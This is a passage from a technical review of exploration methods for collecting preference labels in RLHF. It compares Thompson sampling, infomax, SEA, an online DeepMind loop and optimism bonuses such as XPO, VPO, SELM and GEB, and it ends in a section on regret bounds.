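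But DPO cannot be the whole explanation, because the reward model trained on those pairs also did worse than one trained on random pairs. The candidate pool probably matters too. With 30 models to choose from, double Thompson sampling selected responses that averaged 4.72 out of 5, so its dataset contained few bad answers. RewardBench 2 covers factual errors, safety and failures to follow precise instructions, and a reward model can't easily learn to spot faults it has rarely seen. In 2024 all the candidates came from Gemini Nano, and so did the test responses. Even that model's best responses presumably had visible weaknesses.

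Another result from Melikidze and colleagues suggests that the gain depends on which models are in the pool. When they limited double reversed Thompson sampling to the 15 largest models, its policy gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, slightly less than double Thompson sampling achieved with all 30. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 0.090. A rule that selects for a quality gap needs some poor responses to choose from, so its advantage could be much smaller in the usual loop, where one policy generates every candidate.

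Drawing each response's reward separately may have further disadvantaged double Thompson sampling, because separate draws can reverse an order on which all the heads agree, as with C and D. This happens often for close pairs. If every head scores response X above response Y by 0.3 and both scores have a standard deviation of 1, uniform draws from intervals extending one standard deviation on each side of the mean scores put Y first about 36% of the time. The 2026 version is therefore more likely than the 2024 version to waste labels on such pairs.

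Label noise is a less convincing explanation. Random labels make close comparisons less informative, which should have hurt double Thompson sampling in 2024, but it won. The fixed judge creates a different problem because it always picks a response that scores 4.86 over one that scores 4.85, and DPO treats that result like any other win. The judge agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time on AlpacaEval 2's data, so many of its narrow verdicts may be wrong.

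A system with a reward model can avoid the conflict by using different pairs for labeling and for policy training. Asghari and colleagues send one pair per prompt to the rater and update the reward model. They then train the policy on that pair and on the candidates that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest, which no rater has compared. The strength of each policy update depends on p − ½, where p is now the reward model's estimate, so a pair with a clear gap changes the policy much more than a near-tie does.

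## Collecting comparisons while the language model is being trained

In the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues and of Melikidze and colleagues, the language models that wrote the candidates did not change as labels arrived, so no selection rule could choose a response that those models never wrote. If the policy learns from each batch of labels, its later candidates improve. But the reward model then has to score responses unlike those it was trained on, and errors in one model can make the other worse.

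### The ceiling of a fixed generator

Picking the best of N candidates can multiply a response's frequency by at most N, no matter how many labels the reward model was trained on. If a fixed policy writes an excellent response one time in a million, even a perfect reward model choosing from 100 candidates could return it only about once in 10,000 prompts.

Policy training has no such limit, because the optimal policy can put high probability on a response that the reference model almost never writes.

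Training can reach such a response in stages. Suppose it combines two unusual traits that occur independently, each in one response out of 1,000. With 64 prompts in a batch and 16 candidates per prompt, each trait appears for about one prompt per batch, but the two appear together only about once in a thousand batches. If raters like both traits and training raises the frequency of each to one response in ten, the combination appears in one response out of 100, and about nine or ten prompts per batch have a candidate with both.

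Liu and colleagues observed the ceiling in a variant of their system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment). SEA normally trains an ensemble and a policy together, but in this variant they trained only the ensemble and used it to pick the best of several responses from the fixed starting model, as in the 2024 experiment. The win rate stopped improving once the ensemble had converged, which they attribute to the limited quality of the fixed policy.

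### What a moving policy does to the reward model

The reward model's training set changes as the policy changes. Early labels cover responses that the policy may no longer generate, while the newest responses have few labels or none. A reward model trained mainly on recent labels can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Liu and colleagues train their ensemble on random batches drawn from all the real labels collected so far, but they leave forgetting to future work.

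The two models can also destabilize each other. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes that kind more common. Labels can correct the mistake only if raters see such responses before the policy has moved too far. Asghari and colleagues say that performance commonly "tanks" during RLHF, and that they had to overcome this before online training could deliver its gains.

### SEA's two ways to choose a second response

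SEA uses 20 ensemble heads on a small frozen backbone with 0.4 billion parameters. For each prompt, it works as follows.

1. The latest policy writes 20 candidates.
2. The algorithm draws a head at random and takes its highest-scoring candidate as the first response.
3. It picks a second response by one of two rules, depending on who will read the pair.
4. Either the rater labels the pair, or a randomly drawn head does.
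5. The heads train on the rater's labels only.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of label, using DPO or a similar loss.

For a deployed assistant, whose users read both responses, step 3 uses double Thompson sampling. For paid annotation, it instead picks the candidate whose predicted chance of beating the first response varies most across the heads. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the second rule. When only the final policy matters, ordinary Thompson sampling can spend a long time on responses that are confidently predicted to be good but are not the best, and so neglect others that might be better.

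In the earlier example with five responses, the deployed rule always sends A and C. The paid-annotation rule starts with A 60% of the time and pairs it with C. The other 40% of the time, it starts with C and pairs it with B, because the heads disagree slightly more about C against B than about C against A. It never sends D and E, the pair infomax would choose. The rule therefore selects informative comparisons that always include a possible winner.

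### Searching for the response a head likes best

Ideal Thompson sampling would search every possible text for the one that the drawn head scores highest. SEA searches only the 20 candidates, so its success depends on whether the policy generates responses that the head would score highly. Training the policy on real labels helps because it makes good responses more common. But Liu and colleagues worry that a policy trained only on those labels averages out the differences between heads and seldom generates a response that only one head scores highly.

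Liu and colleagues therefore let the heads label some pairs. After the first 1,000 samples, the rater labels about 70% of the policy's training pairs and randomly drawn heads label the other 30%. They compare this to Dyna, a reinforcement-learning design in which an agent learns partly from a model of its environment.

It is less clear that the labels generated by the heads preserve the heads' disagreements. If the heads split evenly between two responses, their labels' effects on the policy roughly cancel. On average, the policy moves towards what most heads prefer. The generated labels may help mainly by getting more training out of each real label.

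### Results on Reddit summaries

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already trained by imitation to write summaries. Training used 50,000 prompts and at most 50,000 labels from a simulated rater, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. The label always favored the response with the higher score, so the labels had no noise. Each result is the average of three runs.

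Liu and colleagues compared SEA with offline training, passive online training, and two other methods of active exploration. APL (active preference learning) chooses pairs using the policy's implicit reward, and XPO (exploratory preference optimization) adds an optimism bonus to the DPO loss. They reimplemented both methods fully online because the original experiments had used only a few rounds of collection.

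| Method, trained with DPO | 1 billion parameters | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| APL against passive online training | Needed far fewer labels | Advantage shrank, and had almost vanished at 6.9 billion |
| XPO against passive online training | Slightly better final policy | No improvement |
| SEA against passive online training | Better | Better at both sizes |

Passive online training, which does not use uncertainty, beat offline training in every setting. SEA improved on passive online training at all three model sizes and with all three losses tested, which were DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC penalizes margins between winner and loser that fall below a minimum. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online training to reach the same win rates. At 1 billion parameters, SEA's gain was much larger with DPO than with the other two losses.

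Small experiments can be misleading. APL appeared to save many labels with the smallest model, but the results with larger models did not support that conclusion.

When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as rater, the curves became noisier and the ranking of the two rival methods, APL and XPO, reversed. APL learned quickly at first but ended below passive online training, while XPO ended above it. SEA still did best.

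### Which parts of SEA matter

Both main parts of the system helped in the ablations, which all used the smallest model with DPO. Active selection beat passive sampling, and letting the heads label some of the policy's training pairs added a further gain. The ranking was the same whether the policy answered each test prompt directly or the ensemble picked the best of several responses.

In the best-of-several test, the passive version and the simpler active version both trained a policy and an ensemble, and differed only in how they chose pairs. This comparison is therefore cleaner than that of SEA with ordinary online DPO, which has no reward model. SEA's backbone came from LLM-Blender, which was built to compare the outputs of different language models, so SEA may have started with some knowledge of preferences that online DPO lacked.

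Even the cleaner comparison does not isolate the effect of using uncertainty. SEA picks promising responses from 20 candidates, whereas passive sampling does not select among responses. Sending the rater the two candidates that an ordinary reward model scored highest might have produced some of the same gain, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

They compared three selection rules that all use the ensemble. They evaluated both the responses the rater saw during training and the trained policy's responses to held-out prompts.

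| Selection rule | Pair in the five-response example | Responses shown to the rater | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed use | A and C | Best | Worst |
| Paid annotation | A and C, or C and B | Middle | Best |
| Largest spread in the score difference | D and E | Worst | Middle |

The rules did best at the jobs Liu and colleagues intended them for. Double Thompson sampling had easily beaten infomax in 2024, when the policy was fixed, but it now produced a worse policy than choosing by uncertainty alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two responses it selects are often similar in quality, which gives DPO little to learn from. Melikidze and colleagues' later results with DPO fit that explanation.

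The rule in the bottom row is close to infomax, but it measures disagreement about scores rather than about the chance of winning. If one head puts the first response ahead by 5 and another puts it ahead by 10, they disagree a lot about the scores, but both give the first response more than a 99% chance of winning. This rule might choose that pair, which infomax would ignore, so the experiment may understate how well infomax would have done.

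### Asghari and colleagues' loop, step by step

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a larger system. Its policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, learns from a reward model rather than through DPO. Each cycle has seven steps.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, infomax picks one pair, using the 100 ensemble members.
3. The simulated rater returns one label per pair.
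4. The main reward model and the ensemble both train on the 64 labels.
5. The policy takes a step based on the labeled pairs, using the updated reward model's estimates.
6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. No rater sees these. The reward model scores them, and the system pairs the highest with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest.
7. The policy takes another step based on these pairs, and the next cycle begins.

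Step 6 serves a similar purpose to the free labels in SEA, since it lets the policy learn from unlabeled prompts. It also adds computation. Each label comes with 32 generated responses, so 20,000 labels require 640,000 responses.

In SEA, randomly drawn heads label some of the policy's training data. The policy in Asghari and colleagues' system instead learns only from the main reward model's single estimate, and the ensemble affects the policy only through the choice of pairs to label.

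### The policy update and its positive constant

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a response more likely when its signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. For a response y₁ compared with y₂, the signal is

s = p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) − ½ + ε,

and the policy's weights move in the direction s ∇ log π(y₁ | x). Here p is the reward model's estimate and ε is a small positive constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge".

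The system uses each pair from step 6 in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response a 95% chance of winning, the two signals are 0.45 and −0.45 without the constant ε. With ε = 0.05, a value invented for this example, they become 0.50 and −0.40. If the two responses are almost tied, with p within 0.05 of one half, both signals are positive and the policy learns to write both more often.

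Adding the updates for the two orders gives

(p − ½) [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)] + ε [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x)].

The first part is the same contrast between the winning and losing responses that DPO uses. The second part raises the probability of text the policy has just generated, whichever response is better.

This small pull could matter because the system selects its pairs for high scores, low scores or disagreement, so the pull may not average out to zero. It would average out if the pairs were ordinary samples from the current policy, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one and cannot all rise together.

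Research on off-policy training, where a policy learns from responses generated by another policy or an older version of itself, suggests how the nudge could help. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), a constant shift that weakens negative signals amounts to adding some imitation of the sampled responses. This keeps the policy close to the kinds of response in the data and away from those that only its own reward model rates highly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reaches a similar result, but finds that stability is generally guaranteed only if the shift is large enough to cancel the most negative reward. In Asghari and colleagues' update, where the signal can fall almost to −½, that would take a constant of nearly ½. The guarantee doesn't cover a small nudge, so the support for using one is empirical.

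Negative signals are risky because the probability they remove goes mostly to responses the policy already favors. Suppose a simple policy has a separate adjustable score for each of three responses, which it writes 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. A negative signal on the rarest response raises the score of the most common one ten times as much as that of the second. Repeated many times, such updates concentrate the policy on what it already writes. In a preliminary experiment in *BAPO* (2025), including more of the unlikely tokens with negative signals in the update worsened performance and sped up the loss of variety. Including more of the unlikely tokens with positive signals improved performance and slowed that loss. Once a policy has lost its variety, the selection rule also has only 16 nearly identical responses to choose from.

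### Twenty thousand labels against two hundred thousand

Asghari and colleagues compared four systems: offline collection, periodic collection, online collection, and online collection with infomax. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences. A system's win rate is how often the rater preferred its responses to those of the starting policy.

All three alternatives did much better than offline collection, and infomax did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline collection reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate their curves to predict a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, but they did not measure a gain of that size.

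To illustrate the improvement, they give a multiple-choice problem about how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that the person would have walked 20 km farther at 14 km/h. The policy trained with infomax correctly answers 50 km, while the offline policy answers 33.3 km. But the offline policy sets up the right equations and only makes a mistake in subtracting one fraction from another, so the example is weak evidence about what the policy trained with infomax learned from the extra exploration.

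The tenfold saving combines several changes.

| Step from one system to the next | What changes |
|---|---|
| Offline to periodic | A newer policy writes the responses after every 25,600 labels |
| Periodic to online | Both models learn after every 64 labels and never start over |
| Online to online with infomax | The ensemble chooses the pair, and the main reward model has a larger head |

Only the last step, infomax, uses uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the work, interprets the results to mean that periodic and plain online training help but do not close the gap. This suggests that infomax contributed something beyond online training.

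The last step's contribution depends on how many labels plain online training needs to reach the same win rate, but Asghari and colleagues report only the combined saving. If plain online training needed 50,000 labels, it would account for a factor of four and the last step for a factor of 2.5. If it needed 150,000, the factors would be 1.3 and 7.5. The larger head probably explains little of the difference, since wider reward networks barely helped in the 2024 experiment, although the backbone there was frozen.

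Offline collection is also an easy baseline to beat, because all 200,000 of its labels compare responses from the starting policy. Periodic collection also uses only the starting policy's responses for its first 25,600 labels, so it has the same disadvantage at 20,000 labels.

For the same reason, the tenfold figure is not evidence that this system is more efficient than SEA. Liu and colleagues measured their two- to fivefold saving against passive online training, a much stronger baseline.

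The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy that learned the rater's quirks would score well in both training and evaluation. The Weekly Salt considers the gain solid within the simulation but less certain to hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models. Outside groups can't easily check the result, because Asghari and colleagues withhold some details needed to reproduce the experiment, and Google has not released the weights of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

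### Why infomax may suit a moving policy

Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with double Thompson sampling, although three of them had worked on the 2024 study, which found it far better than infomax in the long run. Without that comparison, any explanation of why infomax works well here is conjecture.

A changing policy may keep the reward model in the early stage of learning, where infomax did well in 2024. When the policy changes, it produces new kinds of response that the heads have not yet learned to judge, so the reward model still has broad things to learn about what raters like.

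The reward model's accuracy on low-scoring responses also matters more than it did in 2024, because the policy now learns from the lowest-scoring candidates as well as the highest-scoring ones. If the reward model wrongly gives a good response the lowest score, training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

The smaller candidate set may also help. The worst of 16 responses is usually less bad than the worst of 100, so infomax has fewer pairs with very bad responses to choose from.

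SEA's results support only part of this. They suggest that choosing by uncertainty can beat double Thompson sampling while the policy is learning, but the paid-annotation rule, which requires one response to be promising, did better still. Asghari and colleagues' system already has everything that rule needs. Testing the rule against double Thompson sampling and infomax in the same training loop, with the same reward model and policy update, would show whether infomax is the best choice for a changing policy or only better than passive sampling.

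## Building optimism into the training objective

A selection rule can only choose among responses that the policy has generated. Online training changes what the policy generates, but it follows the current reward estimate, which may be wrong about responses that raters have rarely seen. An optimism bonus raises the estimated reward of these responses, so that after training the policy generates them often enough for raters to judge.

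### Optimism about the reward function

However many labels are collected, many reward functions fit the data about equally well. Ordinary training takes the one that fits best, while optimistic training accepts a slightly worse fit if a policy could achieve a higher value under that reward function. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes a learner that considers every reward function whose fit is within some margin of the best. The learner picks the one under which a policy could achieve the highest value, then trains the policy on it.

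*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains why optimism is useful. A policy that acts on an optimistic reward estimate either earns a high reward or produces new responses whose labels show that the estimate was wrong, and the learner then drops it. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward function at random, whereas optimism always takes the most promising one.

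In the earlier sentiment example, the policy wrote "Neutral." 1% of the time. Of two equally credible reward functions, the first gave "Neutral." a 90% chance of beating "Positive." and the second gave it 10%. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes "Neutral." almost every time under the first function and almost never under the second. The highest achievable value, which is the reward minus the penalty for drift, is about 1.7 higher under the first function, so an optimistic learner trains on that one.

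If a rater then prefers "Positive." to "Neutral.", that single label raises the first function's training loss by 2.2 more than the second's. With a bonus weight of 1, this outweighs the 1.7 advantage, and the learner switches to the second function.

### Deriving the one-term bonus

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from this problem:

minimize over r: L(r) − α V(r), where V(r) = max over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

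L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss, and α sets the strength of the optimism. V(r) is the highest penalized value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. It equals the average of β log Z(x) over prompts, which follows from the exact solution of the penalized problem, so finding V(r) doesn't require training a policy for each reward function.

This objective has a flaw. Adding 10 to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raises V(r) by 10, so the learner could collect an unlimited bonus without changing a single prediction. Mei and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the reward to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration distribution, π_cal:

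E_cal[r(x, y)] = 0.

Any reward function can meet this condition if its scores are shifted by a constant, so the condition rules out no set of preferences.

The next step uses the DPO identity, rearranged:

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The left side is the same for every response, so averaging the right side over any distribution of responses gives the same answer. Averaged over π_cal, the reward drops out, which leaves

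V(r) = −β E_cal[log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The reference model is fixed and contributes only a constant. Replacing the reward with the policy, as in DPO, gives the training loss

L_DPO(π) + αβ E_cal[log π(y | x)].

The method needs no ensemble or confidence interval. The policy can lower the added term only by making the calibration responses less likely. If those are typical responses from the reference model, the bonus moves probability away from familiar text. For a fixed dataset, Mei and colleagues reverse the term's sign, so that it acts as pessimism and pulls the policy towards the calibration responses.

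### Where the probability goes

When π_cal is the reference model, V(r) equals β KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the bonus rewards the policy for giving low probability to responses the reference model is likely to write. The usual drift penalty uses the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which penalizes the policy for writing responses the reference model is unlikely to write.

Nothing in the bonus specifies which other responses should gain. For a simple policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, the bonus changes the score of response y in proportion to

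π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the average push is zero. Once labels have changed the policy, the bonus pushes it further in the same direction. Suppose labels in the sentiment example reduce "Negative." from 9% to 3% and the other three responses rise proportionally, so "Positive." goes from 60% to 64% and "Neutral." from 1% to 1.07%. The bonus then pushes up the score of "Positive." 60 times as hard as the score of "Neutral.", although "Neutral." is the untested response.

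The derivation assumes that the learner finds the globally best policy, but training takes small steps from its starting point. Xie and colleagues note that the bonus makes the objective non-convex, so these steps might not reach the best policy, and they expect the problem to get worse as β shrinks. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, which may spread the bonus's effect more usefully than in this example, but the derivation does not guarantee this.

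The bonus is a steady negative signal on ordinary text, so it also works against the affirmative nudge in Asghari and colleagues' system.

### Three versions from May 2024

Three groups published nearly the same bonus within days of one another. Xie and colleagues called their method XPO, Mei and colleagues called theirs VPO, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues called theirs SELM (*Self-Exploring Language Models*, 2024).

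SELM handles the free constant in a different way. Its objective measures how far the best policy's reward exceeds the reference model's average reward, so a constant added to every score cancels out. This is equivalent to using the reference model for calibration. XPO's derivation instead treats text generation as a sequence of token choices, but it arrives at the same term. All three losses have the form

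L_DPO(π) + c × (average of log π(y | x) over calibration responses),

where c is a small positive constant. They differ more in how they collect pairs.

| | XPO | SELM | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration responses | From the reference model | From the reference model | From any fixed distribution |
| Pair for the rater | One response from the current policy, one from the reference model | The best and worst of one new response and two from a dataset | Two responses from the current policy |
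| Reference model | Fixed | Replaced by the new policy after each round | Fixed |

Sampling matters because the bonus can make the policy favor one response too strongly. Once the policy in the sentiment example writes "Neutral." almost every time, two samples from it are usually identical, so labeling them does not test whether "Neutral." beats "Positive." XPO gets that comparison by drawing one of the two responses from the reference model. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration even when the reference model covers the good responses, and Li and Yan find this problem in VPO. A weak reference model is also a problem, because the current policy's response then nearly always wins.

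To show that SELM explores selectively, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bonus lowers the probability of responses with a low implicit reward. But the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so the policy that minimizes it under their drift penalty is the reference model, whatever the policy's weights are. The theorem therefore shows that SELM makes the reference model's typical responses less likely, whether or not they are poor. Plain DPO already does this to some extent because, as Zhang and colleagues note, any departure from the reference model lowers the average log probability of the reference model's responses.

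### The 2024 experiments

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a preference model as the rater. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds on the UltraFeedback dataset, with a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model as the rater. Both compared their method with iterative DPO, which is the same procedure without the bonus. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use an AI judge to compare answers, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores here are corrected for response length.

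| Method, model and test | Start | DPO, round 3 | Bonus, round 3 | Bonus's lead in rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 | −1.13, 0.97, 2.02 |
| XPO, Llama 3, Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | −0.5, 3.1, 2.3 |
| SELM, Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.41 | 22.19 | 24.25 | −0.01, −0.28, 2.06 |
| SELM, Llama 3 Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.92 | 33.17 | 34.67 | 0.20, −0.38, 1.50 |

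Most of the improvement over the starting models came from iterative DPO, and the bonus added about two points. Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can change the win rate by three to four points on both chat tests, so their result alone does not establish that the bonus helps. XPO scored 76.0 on the GSM8K math problems, compared with 72.9 for iterative DPO and 73.5 before training.

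In the first round, both methods learned from responses by the same starting model and differed only in their loss, and the bonus gave no consistent advantage. It led in all four rows only in the third round, after the two methods had collected different data. We would expect this pattern if the bonus helped by producing better comparisons, but random variation could also produce it.

With two rounds of labels, XPO still scored below iterative DPO with three on both chat tests. SELM saved more labels. With the Zephyr model, it beat iterative DPO in direct comparisons even when DPO had twice as much data. But DPO had nearly stopped improving, gaining only 0.07 points on AlpacaEval 2 between its second and third rounds, so more data could not have helped it much.

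The strength of the bonus needed careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried four values from 0.0001 to 0.005. On Zephyr, SELM behaved almost exactly like iterative DPO at the lowest value, and large values made it overly optimistic and less effective. They chose the lowest value for Llama 3, which leaves some doubt about how much the bonus contributed there. In Liu and colleagues' fully online tests, XPO's advantage disappeared with larger models.

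### The claim that the bonus does nothing

In October 2025, Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argued that the theory behind these methods fails. They consider a reward model trained to minimize L(r) − α V(r), as above, and substitute the policy's implicit reward, r = β log(π/π_ref). The bonus becomes

V = β log E_ref[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = β log 1 = 0.

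The ratio π/π_ref averages to 1 under the reference model because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and the loss reduces to plain DPO.

The second result covers other penalties for drifting from the reference model. The standard penalty, the reverse KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), belongs to a family that also includes the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the Hellinger distance. With the forward divergence, the same substitution turns the bonus into the reference model's average of log(π/π_ref). That average is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so the bonus favors a return to text the reference model is likely to produce. The Hellinger distance has a similar effect.

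Li and colleagues tested this version of the bonus on two models. Under reverse KL, it produced the same scores as DPO, as the algebra implies. Under the other two divergences, its win rate was 1.2 to 3.6 points below DPO's in three of four cases and 0.6 points above it in the fourth.

### What the claim leaves standing

The argument depends on the choice of the reward's additive constant. Many reward functions lead to the same policy, and the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) is the one for which log Z(x) is zero. With this choice, every reward function has an achievable value of zero, so the learner cannot use that value to compare them.

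The two functions for "Neutral." show what this choice does.

| How the constant is fixed | V if raters like "Neutral." | V if raters dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Left free | Any number | Any number |
| Implicit reward, as in the lemma | 0 | 0 |
| Mean reward of zero under the reference model | 2.03 | 0.32 |

With the mean fixed at zero, the bonus favors the optimistic function over the other. VPO imposes this condition explicitly, SELM gets the same result by subtracting the reference model's reward, and XPO's loss already contains only the term that remains. The lemma therefore does not apply to any of the three methods as published, but it does show that an implementation that fails to fix the constant loses the bonus entirely.

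Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the published losses differ from their lemma's setting and remain effective in practice. They describe the differences as adaptations that cannot extend beyond the KL divergence. But fixing the mean under the reference model also repairs the bonus for other divergences. With the forward divergence, and u = π/π_ref, the bonus becomes

β E_ref[log u + 1/u − 1].

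This bonus is zero when the policy equals the reference model and positive otherwise, so it again rewards departing from that model. It meets Li and colleagues' stricter definition of optimism only for responses whose probability is less than twice their probability under the reference model. They did not test a bonus of this kind.

A separate criticism of VPO is stronger. Li and colleagues say that its implementation replaces the calibration distribution with rejected responses, the losers of past comparisons, whose average reward is not zero. Shifting the scores can always make that average zero, so the algebra still holds within a round. However, the theory requires a distribution that does not depend on the algorithm, and the set of rejected responses changes with the policy and the labels.

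### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a broader family of bonuses. Their condition for optimism is that the bonus should favor raising a response's probability more strongly the less often past policies wrote it. Past policies are awkward to combine, so in practice they use the reference model instead. Under reverse KL, and leaving out constants, their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is

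E_ref[u(x, y)],

where u is a positive function that falls as π(y | x) rises. They test −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), with constants added where needed to keep u positive. Choosing −log π gives the term in XPO and SELM.

GEB lets the designer choose u, which makes the method flexible but loosens its connection to rewards. In the original derivation, the logarithm came from calculating the value attainable under a reward function, whereas GEB's theory requires only that u discourage responses the reference model already tends to write.

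The main experiment ran three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. The win rates below compare each final policy with its starting model, under the standard KL penalty.

| Loss | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB with −π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB with 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
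| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 |

SELM and XPO each beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other, while VPO roughly matched DPO on one and did worse on the other. Li and colleagues repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times and found standard deviations of around one point, so the single results for the older bonuses are hard to distinguish from no effect. In the repeated runs, GEB beat DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama 3. Across both models and three divergences, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had p-values below 0.05. These results support a small gain over DPO but not a clear ranking of the bonuses.

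The evidence that GEB broadened exploration is weaker. Its policies sampled more responses that had low probability under the reference model. But the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB, so the wording was barely more varied.

Part of the gain may come from lowering the probability of rejected responses more than DPO already does. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, and in every setting they report, this worked better than applying it to all responses. They justify the restriction by arguing that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is applied to, so if rejected responses did lie in those regions, it would discourage the kind of text it is supposed to promote.

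GEB's largest gains came on problems selected to require exploration. Li and colleagues removed the math problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. An automatic checker labeled the answers, and each training pair had one correct and one wrong response. The final test counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
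|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| GEB, range over three versions | 92.8–93.0 | 64.6–65.8 | 28.2–29.5 |

This fits the theory better than the chat results do, because a bonus for unfamiliar responses should help most when the familiar ones are wrong. The experiment did not include the older bonuses (XPO, SELM and VPO), so it does not show whether they would have done as well. It also used verified answers rather than preferences, which makes an unusual but correct solution easier to recognize.

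### Low probability in place of uncertainty

These bonuses use low probability under a reference or past policy as a substitute for measuring how uncertain the reward is, on the assumption that raters have seen few of the responses that the model rarely writes. The labels limit the optimism only indirectly, through the DPO part of the loss, which increases when training inflates the reward of a response that raters have rejected.

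This approach has the advantage of needing less computation. Zhang and colleagues report that their method adds almost no computation to iterative DPO, and XPO needs only two responses per prompt. Asghari and colleagues' system needs an ensemble and 32 responses for each label.

The substitute is inaccurate in both directions. The bonus counts a rude answer as unexplored if it is rare on a given prompt, even when the ensemble has learned from labels on other prompts that raters dislike rudeness and its heads agree that the answer is poor. Common responses can also be uncertain. In the five-response example, the policy writes every response equally often, so the probabilities don't favor exploring C, even though the ensemble's heads disagree about whether C is the best.

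Length also distorts the measure. If each token has a 50% chance, a response of 200 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than one of 100 tokens, although raters may be equally familiar with both. But this did not make SELM's answers noticeably longer than those from iterative DPO.

Count-based bonuses come closer to measuring what raters have seen. If every response had its own feature, the uncertainty measure b that Das and colleagues use would be 1/√(λ + n/4) after n evenly matched comparisons. With λ = 1, b falls from 1 with no labels to 0.71 after four and 0.20 after 100, so the bonus shrinks as labels accumulate. Exact counts don't work for language models because almost every response is new. COPO (count-based online preference optimization), a 2025 method, therefore uses a small additional network to estimate a count for each prompt and response. This is more complex than a one-term bonus,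 but it provides a signal that depends on the data already collected.

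## What regret bounds show, and when greedy sampling is enough

A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much quality a learner can lose on any problem that meets certain assumptions, including problems that nobody has tried in an experiment. Most of the bounds for language models count the penalty on drift as part of quality. If π* is the best penalized policy and πₜ is the learner's policy in round t, the regret over T rounds is

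Regret(T) = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)], where J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many labels when total regret grows like √T, and slightly more than twice as many when it grows like log T. These rates leave out constant factors, which can be enormous.

### What one comparison narrows

The simplest case is the one that Das and colleagues assume, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features φ(x, y). Without their weighting for how close each past comparison was, their uncertainty measure for a pair becomes the width

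w = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z), where Σ = λI + Σₛ zₛ zₛᵀ.

As before, z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference between the two responses' features, and the sum runs over the pairs already labeled.

Suppose there are two features. The first is 1 if a response includes an example and 0 if not. The second is 1 for a long response, 0 for a medium one and −1 for a short one. With λ = 1, labels comparing a long response with a short one, both including an example, have this effect:

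| Pair | z | Width before any labels | After one label | After 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short, both with an example | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Medium with an example, medium without | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long with an example, medium without | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The labels settle how much raters care about length. They reveal nothing about examples, however many the learner collects, because both responses have one.

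### When ordinary sampling misses the best response

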